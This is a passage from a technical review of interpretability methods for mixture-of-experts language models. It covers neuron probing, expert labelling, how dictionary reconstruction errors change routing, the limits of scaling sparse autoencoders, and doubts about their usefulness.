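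However, $z$ is much less sparse than a dictionary's activations. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 6,144 neurons run on every token, compared with 50 or 100 active latents in *Qwen-Scope*. Each expert that didn't run adds a block of zeros, but the neurons inside a chosen expert are nearly all non-zero. In a small MoE with 4,096 neurons running per token, Yang and colleagues found about 4,091 non-zero values with the smooth activation function GELU, and about 166 with ReLU. Large MoE models mostly use smooth functions. Many of the non-zero values are presumably tiny, but a researcher still has to decide which ones to ignore.

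Routing seems to help in small experiments. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that MoE toy models mix fewer features in each neuron than dense ones with the same number of active or total parameters. Yang and colleagues trained small language models on records of chess games, where neurons can be checked against known properties of the board. For each property, they found the neuron that best predicted it, then averaged these neurons' F1 scores. A dense model scored 0.356 and an ordinary MoE with the same active parameters scored 0.424. The MoE had four times as many neurons to choose from, which would raise its score somewhat even if each neuron mixed just as many features. But the extra neurons are also the argument for using MoE neurons, since a wider network has room to give more features a neuron of their own.

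### Probing single neurons

Herbst and colleagues tested the idea on full-sized language models with k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. For a concept such as "inside a LaTeX fraction", they compared each neuron's average activation on tokens inside fractions with its average on other tokens. They kept the $k$ neurons with the largest difference, trained a linear classifier on those alone, and measured its F1 on held-out tokens. If $k = 1$ works nearly as well as $k = 64$, a single neuron represents the concept.

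They used 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, LaTeX, code and surface features such as capital letters. They compared six MoE models, including OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with six dense models, matched by active parameters where possible. For each concept and each $k$, they reported results for the best layer of each dense model and the best single expert of each MoE.

The MoE models scored higher on nearly every concept. The gap was widest at $k = 1$, where experts often had almost perfect scores. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same number of total parameters but uses roughly seven times as many per token. The share of experts that run also seemed to matter. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, beat the dense models but scored noticeably below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs one in sixteen. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser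 routing makes neurons cleaner. They didn't have the computing power to test DeepSeek-V3, which runs one in 32, but they expect the same result.

The method probably inflates the MoE scores, though. Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens for each concept, then kept only those that the router sent to the expert being tested. They don't mention rebalancing the remaining tokens. If the router sends an expert mostly LaTeX, so that 90% of its remaining tokens are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95, whichever neuron it uses. This imbalance would produce near-perfect scores at $k = 1$ and higher scores in models with more specialised experts, so it could also explain the trend with sparsity.

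Herbst and colleagues appear to have chosen the best experts by their scores on the test tokens, which would inflate those scores through luck. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts across its layers, and each would receive on average about 312 of a concept's 5,000 tokens, leaving 78 for the test. If every expert had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of the 6,144 would score about 95% by chance. The effect is smaller in a dense model, which has only a few dozen layers to choose from and 1,250 test tokens for each.

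A better test would use all 5,000 tokens, count a neuron as zero wherever its expert didn't run, and choose the expert on separate data. The neuron would still benefit from the router's filtering, but its score would drop for every positive token its expert didn't receive. Yang and colleagues scored their chess models on $z$, which includes those zeros, and the MoE's advantage there was much smaller. So routing probably makes neurons cleaner, but it is still unclear by how much in a large model.

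### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also propose describing each expert as a whole instead of its individual neurons. DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed experts and about 30 million neurons in its MoE layers, so this would require far fewer descriptions.

They ran 2 million tokens of text through each model in passages of 32 tokens. For each expert, they ranked the passages by the largest norm that its weighted output $g_i(x)E_i(x)$ reached at any token, and kept the top 40. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a one-sentence label based on 20 of these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely. It then used the label to distinguish ten of the remaining passages from ten belonging to other experts. They labeled all 1,088 experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B were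 above 0.9.

Lasy and colleagues got much lower scores for the same method in a test with fewer positive passages. The choice of passages is another reason for caution, because the label only has to fit the 40 passages with the strongest output, while an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would run on 125,000 of the 2 million tokens.

Some of the labels are also too vague for a reader to tell experts apart or learn what a layer does. At layer 4 of ERNIE, 22 of the 64 labels begin with "mid-word", "sub-word" or a close variant. Expert 32 is labeled "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns", and expert 38 is labeled "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms".

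Other labels are much more specific. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in the layer before it completes role-playing game jargon. Herbst and colleagues measured how much each expert differs from the rest of its layer, both in the tokens it receives and in the tokens its output promotes, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. With the vocabulary divided into 5,000 groups, the LaTeX expert scored 0.065 for what it receives and 0.349 for what it promotes. The role-playing expert scored 0.102 and 0.417. These scores give some support to the idea that an expert can process many kinds of token and still make a distinctive contribution. Not every expert fits this pattern, since one that handles fragments of Asian and African names scored 0.176 for what it receives and 0.130 for what it promotes.

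To check whether the labels match what experts do, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 OLMoE experts and had Gemini write 20 sentences for each from its label alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score. In most cases, the expected expert was in the top eight.

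Being in the top eight is a very low bar because only eight experts run on a token, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all is in the top eight automatically. The control is also weak. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80% of the time, but a randomly chosen expert would be inactive 87.5% of the time. Experts did run consistently on sentences written from their own labels, which is the informative result because it means the labels predict routing. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they never removed an expert to see whether the prediction changed.

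They describe five failures, with F1 scores from 0.18 to 0.46. In most of them, Gemini's label described a detail of the examples. One ERNIE expert runs on explanations in general, but 12 of its 20 passages had "this" or "that" as the subject, so the label required one of those words. Every passage that matched the label was correct, but the label matched only one in ten of the passages the expert runs on. For an OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the label covered only abbreviations. The expert also completes words like "jungle" and "answers", as well as file paths and web addresses. A better description might have fixed the ERNIE label, but one sentence may be too short to describe the OLMoE expert. Zhuo and colleagues found similar mixtures in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a researcher would need neurons or latents to separate them.

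### Comparing an MoE with a dense model

If routing separates features, an MoE should represent things differently from a dense model trained on the same text. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) trained a five-layer model of each kind, with the same number of active parameters, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. It then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of each model's third layer. A crosscoder is an SAE whose latents each have two decoder vectors, one for each model, so it can show which features the models share.

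The lengths of the two decoder vectors, $\lVert d^{\text{dense}}\rVert$ and $\lVert d^{\text{MoE}}\rVert$, show which model uses a latent:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^{\text{dense}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{MoE}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{dense}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{MoE}}\rVert)} + 1\right)$$

A latent with lengths of 2 for the dense model and 0.5 for the MoE has $\Delta = 0.875$. Chaudhari and colleagues count latents with $\Delta$ above 0.7 as exclusive to the dense model, those below 0.3 as exclusive to the MoE, and the rest as shared. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the MoE.

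They take this to mean that the MoE has fewer but more specialised features. Their figures don't fit that well. A specialised latent should rarely be active, but the MoE's exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's were active less often.

The shared count is also unreliable. Chaudhari and colleagues forced some latents to have the same decoder vector in both models. Many of the other latents they counted as shared had decoder vectors that pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models. These could still represent the same feature, because the models were trained separately and have no common coordinates. But equal lengths are weak evidence that two features match, and nobody examined what the latents represent. The values of $\Delta$ also didn't fall into three clear groups, so moving the cut-offs would change the counts.

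There is little reason to expect these counts to carry over to large models. Five layers and a billion tokens are tiny by current standards, and the data came from three very distinct sources, which may be unusually easy for a router to separate. The comparison also provides no evidence about neurons, since the crosscoder uses the layers' full outputs. Repeating it at the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would require a dense model trained on the same data, which would take far more compute to train than any dictionary.

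### A baseline that needs no training

Comparing neurons and latents on the same task would settle the question directly. Bistras and Johnson describe such a comparison for NR-SAE but haven't run it. Each hidden neuron adds a term $h_j\,w_j$ to its expert's output, where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The neuron baseline keeps only the four terms with the largest norms for each chosen expert. With eight experts, it keeps 32 terms per token, the same limit as NR-SAE.

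The match isn't perfect, because each expert has 704 neurons to choose from instead of 512 latents, and neurons can have negative activations. The baseline also has to run the expert to get the activations, so it can't replace a transcoder.

Keeping only some of an expert's neurons can reconstruct its output poorly when the neurons' contributions partly cancel. In the toy layer, expert 1's output of $(4, 0)$ is the sum of two neurons' contributions, $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Keeping only the longer one leaves a squared error of 10, compared with the output's squared length of 16. If the expert often writes along $(1, 0)$, a trained dictionary could learn a latent for that direction and reconstruct the output exactly.

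The benchmark is NR-SAE's explained variance of 0.518. As a rough chance baseline, suppose that each neuron's activation is the product of two independent draws from a normal distribution, that the activation function sets half of these products to zero, and that the columns are orthogonal and equally long. The four largest of 704 terms would then account for roughly a fifth of the squared output. Real experts could do much better if a few neurons dominate on each token, as Herbst and colleagues' results would suggest. If four neurons reached about 0.52, there would be little reason to train a dictionary on that layer's expert outputs.

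Even if the dictionary does better when both methods use four terms per expert, it may not be worth training, since a researcher can keep more neurons without training anything. The useful comparison is how many neurons it takes to match the dictionary, measured by putting each approximation back in the model and checking how well the model still predicts text. If 20 neurons per expert did as well as four latents, then with eight active experts the researcher would have to choose between reading 160 neurons and 32 latents on every token. The dictionary would clearly be worth training if matching it took hundreds of neurons and its latents were at least as easy to describe.

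*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes the same demand of dictionary research in general. It notes that Ameisen and colleagues never tested their circuit-tracing method with neurons in place of the cross-layer transcoder, so nobody knows how much the transcoder adds. It also concedes that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to read, and calls for ways to group them.

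Using the experts' neurons instead of a trained dictionary doesn't reduce the number of descriptions needed. If positive and negative activations mean different things, each neuron needs two descriptions. That comes to about 61 million for DeepSeek-V3's MoE layers, roughly as many as for dictionaries with a million latents in each of the 58 layers.

### Models designed to be readable

Some researchers change the architecture to make the model's own units easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X uses ReLU inside the experts and routes tokens to the experts with the fewest active neurons. Park and colleagues' Monet has 262,144 tiny experts per layer, assembled from two sets of 512 parts to save memory. In Mankash, Prasad and colleagues' *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), each expert can write to only one entry of the layer's output, so no two experts overlap.

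| Design | Largest model | Compared with | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 555M active parameters | Ordinary MoE of the same shape | Perplexity on web text 14.78, against 15.43 (lower is better) |
| Monet | 4.1B parameters | Dense model, 3.8B | Average of eight benchmarks 0.511, against 0.520 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274M parameters | Ordinary MoE, 364M | Loss 2.417, against 2.22 (lower is better) |

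MoE-X and Monet lose little or no performance at these sizes. The Mixture of Wide Experts performs slightly better than a dense model with the same active computation, but its perplexity is about 22% higher than the ordinary MoE's.

The gains in readability are less certain. Language models could describe the neurons of the larger MoE-X better than the latents of an SAE, but that SAE was trained on the much smaller GPT-2 Small. On Yang and colleagues' chess test, Monet's best score was 0.312, below even the dense model's 0.356. Mankash and colleagues scored how specifically a language model could describe each entry of a layer's output. Their design scored 0.523, and an SAE still raised that to 0.556. The ordinary MoE scored only 0.268, no better than randomly chosen directions, which shows that routing alone doesn't make the layer's output readable. They didn't test the experts' hidden neurons,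 so this result doesn't count against those.

None of this helps a researcher who wants to understand DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, because the developer has to choose the design before training. A readable model trained afterwards would have different weights and might solve the same problems differently. Yang and colleagues started their chess version of MoE-X from the weights of a dense model, but further training produced a new model, and understanding it wouldn't explain the original.

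## Difficulties that more hardware would not remove

With unlimited GPUs, a researcher could train a dictionary of almost any size on activations from DeepSeek-V3, but some problems would remain. Routing changes and features shared between experts are specific to MoE models. Reconstruction error, rare concepts and unstable latents also affect dictionaries for dense models.

### Reconstructions that change later routing

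When researchers replace an activation in an MoE model with its reconstruction, the error reaches the router of every later layer and can change which experts run there.

A small reconstruction error can change which expert a later router picks if two experts are nearly tied. In the first section, a dictionary with three latents reconstructed the toy layer's output of $(3, 3)$ as $(2.52, 3.36)$, a relative squared error of 2%. The residual stream leaving the layer is then $(3.52, 5.36)$ instead of $(4, 5)$. Suppose the next MoE layer runs one of two experts, and its router scores expert A by the first entry of the stream and expert B by 0.78 times the second. With the original output, A scores 4 and B scores 3.9, so the router picks A. With the reconstruction, A scores 3.52 and B scores about 4.18, so it picks B.

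| | Original activation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $(4, 5)$ | $(3.52, 5.36)$ |
| Score of expert A | 4.00 | 3.52 |
| Score of expert B | 3.90 | 4.18 |
| Output of the expert that runs | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 2)$ |

The squared error is 0.36 in the first layer's output and 8 in the second's.

Nobody seems to have published how often an SAE's reconstructions change routing in later layers. The closest measurements come from quantization, which also disturbs the routers' inputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit and 16-bit weights. The routers kept their original weights, so every change in routing came from errors in their inputs. On average, the top-ranked expert changed on 31% of tokens, and at least one of the eight selected experts changed on 87%.

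The comparison with SAEs is rough, because quantization adds a small error at every layer, while a dictionary adds a large error at one layer. Lasy and colleagues measured an FVU of 23.2% at layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, so the error there is typically about half as large as the activation's distance from the mean ($\sqrt{0.232} \approx 0.48$). An error that large probably changes which experts the router selects for many tokens, at least in the next few layers.

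### Routing's share of the damage

To measure how much of the damage comes from changed routing, a researcher can record which experts run in the original model and force the same choices in the disturbed one. *EAC-MoE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model whose weights were rounded to 3 bits, and also ran the original model with the rounded model's routing. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

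| Weights | Routing from | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original model | 3.84 | 6.51 |
| Original | Rounded model | 4.17 | 6.76 |
| Rounded | Original model | 4.21 | 6.81 |
| Rounded | Rounded model | 4.65 | 7.17 |

The same four runs would work for a dictionary, with the reconstruction in place of the rounded weights. If $L$ is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), routing's share of the damage is

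$$\frac{L_{\text{free}} - L_{\text{fixed}}}{L_{\text{free}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where both $L_{\text{free}}$ and $L_{\text{fixed}}$ use the reconstruction, but $L_{\text{fixed}}$ keeps the original routing. For Chen and colleagues' rounded models, the share is 52% for Mixtral and 53% for DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Some of this comes from the router weights, because Chen and colleagues restored those as well as the choice of experts.

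Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, found a smaller share with a different disturbance, simulated rounding to 4 bits of the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. On OLMoE-1B-7B, routing accounted for 31% of the damage (95% interval 20% to 41%), and for 43% on held-out text. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the original routing removed 41% of the damage. This is a pilot by one independent researcher, and the OLMoE estimate comes from only 96 passages. When Gu used real 4-bit storage instead of a simulation, the estimate was 19% and the interval included zero.

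We can't work out routing's share of the damage for an SAE from these figures, but there is reason to expect it to grow as dictionaries improve. If the error is already small, halving its length also roughly halves the number of tokens for which it can change which experts are chosen. Each swap that still happens changes the layer's output by as much as before, so the damage from routing should roughly halve. The rest of the damage should fall to about a quarter, since a small smooth disturbance usually raises the average loss in proportion to the square of its size. For example, if routing caused 0.03 of a total damage of 0.10, halving the error would leave 0.015 from routing and 0.0175 from everything else, raising routing's share from 30% to 46%.

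Gu's results on this are mixed. In the simulation, routing's share rose from 31% to 58% as the disturbance grew about fivefold, which contradicts the argument. With real low-precision storage, routing's share fell from 19% to 9% as the rounding became coarser, which agrees with the argument. The disturbances in both tests may be too large for the argument to apply.

Swaps between chosen and unchosen experts also limit the use of gradients to estimate the effect of an error. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) proves a formula for the change in loss that holds only if no such swap occurs.

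### How much the choice of expert matters

On most tokens, a different choice of expert barely affects the prediction. Yoon and colleagues compared the standard routing in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternatives. They measured the probability of the actual next token in correct solutions to maths problems.

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Model's own choice | Best of all 33 choices |
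|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or below | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

In the bottom row, the model's own choice was the best of the 33 on only 0.8% of tokens, whereas a random pick would be the best on 3%. The 60.6% overstates what a better router could achieve, because Yoon and colleagues identified the best choice after seeing the next token. But it shows that the choice of experts can change an uncertain prediction a great deal. The effect is smaller in earlier layers: the gap between the last two columns in the bottom row is 11 percentage points in the first layer and 13 in the middle one, compared with 20 in the last.

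The model's own choice of experts gives the correct next token about the same probability as the average alternative does, so a swap caused by a reconstruction could improve the prediction almost as often as it worsens it. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, Gu found that harmful routing changes raised the loss by 0.204, averaged over all tokens, while helpful ones lowered it by 0.182, offsetting about 90% of the increase.

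This cancellation is a problem for interpretability. A model that predicts text equally well but runs different experts isn't working the way the original does, yet a dictionary tested only on average loss would still score well.

### Evaluating a dictionary in a routed model

Developers already hold routing fixed in large models during reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes a method that records the chosen experts during generation and reuses them in training, but recomputes the router weights from the new scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system with this feature, gets the record from SGLang and stores each choice as a 32-bit integer. For DeepSeek-V3, this takes about 1.9 KB per token across all 58 MoE layers.

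A test with fixed routing makes the dictionary look better than it is, because the test reuses the experts chosen from the original activation. If the reconstruction loses information that a later router uses, this test won't detect the loss. A test with free routing includes the effect of that loss but doesn't separate it from other reconstruction errors. Researchers should therefore report both results, along with how often the reconstruction changes which experts each later layer uses.

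Researchers should compare how SAE reconstruction errors affect routing with how random errors of the same length do. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors disturbed GPT-2's predictions considerably more than random ones. If the same is true of routing, counting near ties between experts' router scores would underestimate how many experts change.

Researchers can measure how far the predictions move instead of how good they are, so that helpful and harmful changes don't cancel. One measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of next-token probabilities. If a model gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reconstruction changes these to 45% and 55%, the total variation is 15%. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The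 share of tokens whose most likely next word changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation. The conversion from KL divergence, the more common measure, to this share varied fourfold between models and texts, which makes it harder to use KL divergence to compare dictionaries across studies.

A new training method might reduce the number of changed experts. Chen and colleagues retrained the routers of quantized models to give experts the same scores as before quantization. Early attempts to match every expert's score worked poorly in models with many experts, because most of the error came from experts that had no chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues therefore matched only the highest scores. In Mixtral, with weights averaging about 2 bits, this reduced perplexity from 5.51 to 5.09, compared with 3.84 for the original model.

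Retraining the router would defeat the purpose, since the aim is to understand the original model. But the dictionary's loss could include the same term, which would penalize reconstructions that change the top router scores in later layers. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large MoE. It could make routing changes rarer, but as long as the reconstruction has some error, some tokens will be close enough to a tie for that error to change their experts.

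### Features that several experts write together

Each bank in a per-expert dictionary reconstructs one expert's output, so none of its latents can represent something that exists only in the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. Suppose two experts output $(4, 2)$ and $(4, -2)$, each with a router weight of 0.5. The layer's output is $(4, 0)$, which a whole-layer dictionary can represent with a single latent along $(1, 0)$. Separate banks need one latent for each expert. A person describing those latents might focus on the second entry, which cancels in the sum and so never reaches the rest of the model.

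It isn't clear how common such features are. Zhuo and colleagues found that between 38% and 43% of latents, depending on the layer, don't have exactly one dominant expert. But two experts can dominate a latent without ever running on the same token, and separate banks can represent that latent if each has its own copy.

The figures for single tokens are more direct evidence. At layer 30, experts other than the largest contributor supplied about half of a latent's activation. Some of this may be incidental, because any expert whose output points even slightly towards the latent's encoder vector counts as a contributor. Zhuo and colleagues could test this by checking whether the latent still activates when the smaller contributions are removed.

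Joint features are probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Zhuo and colleagues found that the 10% of expert pairs with the most overlap held about 80% of all latents shared between pairs. When they linked the pairs with substantial overlap, the largest group had ten experts. A researcher could therefore give a few groups of experts a joint bank, or add one bank that is open on every token and reconstructs whatever the others miss in the summed output. Neither needs much extra computation. The joint latents would no longer belong to a single expert, but the contribution formula for whole-layer dictionaries would still show how much each expert adds.

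Changing the model's architecture wouldn't necessarily confine each concept to one expert. In Mankash and colleagues' design, no two experts write to the same entries of the layer's output, which prevents them from overwriting each other. In their test on artificial data, with eight clusters of features and eight experts, overlap between the experts' outputs was therefore zero by construction. But a later layer can still respond to a combination of entries from two experts, so a concept can depend on both.

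### Error that remains as dictionaries grow

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but Gao and colleagues found that the error seems to approach a floor above zero. They fitted a formula to dictionaries for GPT-4's residual stream that they had trained until the error stopped falling. With 128 active latents per token, the formula reduces to

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.177 + 2.14\,n^{-0.221}$$

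where $n$ is the number of latents. The first term is the floor, and only the second shrinks as the dictionary grows.

| Latents | Error that shrinks with size | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 18.5% | 36.2% |
| 1 million | 10.0% | 27.7% |
| 16 million | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.2% | 19.9% |

The last row is far beyond anything Gao and colleagues trained. The floor is also uncertain, since their separate formula for the best error at a given training budget has a floor of 9%. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor slowly, from about 20% with 32 to 16% with 512, but it also gives a person more latents to read on every token.

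Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor. They suggest it may arise because activations contain unstructured noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark looked for such structure in dense models in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A linear map of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. Compared with that half, the rest seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary might still learn. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that something about those passages is hard for this kind of dictionary to represent at any size.

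We don't know whether MoE activations are harder to reconstruct than dense ones. The high error at Qwen3-30B-A3B's layer 30 isn't evidence that they are, because middle layers are also hard to reconstruct in dense models. A fair comparison would need an MoE and a dense model with the same width and training data, and dictionaries with the same numbers of total and active latents. It would also need several dictionary sizes, to tell whether the MoE's error levels off at a higher value or the MoE only needs more latents to reach the same error.

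Reconstruction error alone is a poor way to rank dictionaries. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct every activation exactly and explain nothing, because it would have a latent for each possible direction. But the information lost in reconstruction clearly affects the model's predictions, since GPT-4 running on their reconstructed activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

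More latents would remove some of the reconstruction error, but each further reduction would take much more compute than the last. Removing the rest would require a different kind of dictionary. Engels and colleagues reduced this remaining error by also using the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers, but no known method eliminates it.

### Rare concepts

Training favours latents that reduce the average error most, so rare concepts are the last to get their own latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in a 34-million-latent dictionary, although the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, could list every borough.

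They also found that a concept tends to get its own latent once it appears more often than roughly one token in $n$, where $n$ is the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would then need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. At DeepSeek-V3's width, that dictionary would have 14 trillion parameters.

Such a dictionary would also need a lot of text. The 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 would contain the concept about 14,800 times. A latent for the rarest expert gets roughly as many examples in the earlier estimate, which is probably too few to train it adequately. Just scoring the latents on all that text would take about 200 million GPU-hours, or 70 times as many as training DeepSeek-V3.

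Gao and colleagues' rule that the number of training tokens grows as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, would give a much lower estimate of the training required, but they note that the rule must break down eventually. Going from 65,536 latents to a billion under that rule would reduce the number of tokens per latent by a factor of about 30. If the rule continued to hold for ever larger dictionaries, the average latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

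Routing might help a little. If the router always sends a rare concept to the same DeepSeek-V3 expert, the concept is 32 times as common among that expert's tokens as in the whole text. But if each of the 256 experts has its own bank, each bank has only 1/256 of the latents. If Templeton and colleagues' rule also holds within a bank, the concept must be eight times as common in the text to get a latent as it would with a whole-layer dictionary of the same total size. Matching the whole-layer dictionary would therefore take eight times as many latents. Only 1/32 of them need scoring on each token, so the scoring work would still fall to a quarter.

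A more practical way to find rare concepts is to train a small dictionary on text about one subject, where that subject's concepts are common. A researcher interested in virology could probably find many latents that a general dictionary lacks. But the researcher must already know which subject to choose, so this approach is much less useful for finding a rare behaviour that nobody suspects, which is one of the main reasons to train a dictionary. With more hardware, researchers could find somewhat rarer concepts, but they would not have any more examples of a concept that appears only a few times in all available text.

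### Doubts about dictionaries in any model

Even with enough data and little error, a dictionary may not describe the units that the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random initializations. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, a dense model, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents each shared only about 30% of their latents. TopK dictionaries varied more between runs than older ReLU dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty.

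The latents an SAE learns depend on its dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) found that larger dictionaries add some new information but also divide existing latents into narrower ones. Training a second SAE on the first one's decoder vectors broke latents down further. A latent for Einstein, for example, separated into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany".

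Sparsity causes another fault, called absorption. Suppose one latent represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". If the "short" latent also includes the direction for starting with S, fewer latents need to be active, so training can leave the first latent inactive on that word. Someone reading the first latent's description would wrongly expect it to activate on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues documented such cases in *A Is for Absorption* (2024) and found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

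These findings are evidence against treating any dictionary as a complete list of the model's concepts. They matter less to someone who only needs useful descriptions, because two dictionaries can divide the same concepts differently and both be accurate. But a researcher who finds no latent for a concept such as deception can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it, because another training run might have found one.

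SAE latents may also not be useful enough. Gao and colleagues tested dictionaries on 61 classification tasks, such as recognising a text's sentiment or language, using the single best latent for each. Latents did better than single entries of the residual stream, but that is a weak baseline because a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, can use all the entries at once.

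In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful requests and tested them on kinds of requests that were not in the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than classifiers that used SAE latents. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of SAE research, though it did not consider SAEs useless.

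Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which makes it less likely that the result reflects one unrepresentative task. They included conditions where SAEs seemed likely to help, such as few examples or wrong labels. SAE latents sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

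The best reply is that these tests use SAEs for the wrong job. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that a probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher must already know what to look for. Researchers can use an SAE to find candidate concepts that nobody has labelled. This seems right about what SAEs are for, but it makes them harder to evaluate, because it is difficult to count the important concepts an SAE missed.

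A router is usually a linear map, so it is already a perfect linear probe for which experts will run, and no dictionary could predict its choices better. Lasy and colleagues use SAEs to describe in words why the router selects those experts, which its weights don't provide, but the descriptions are not yet reliable.
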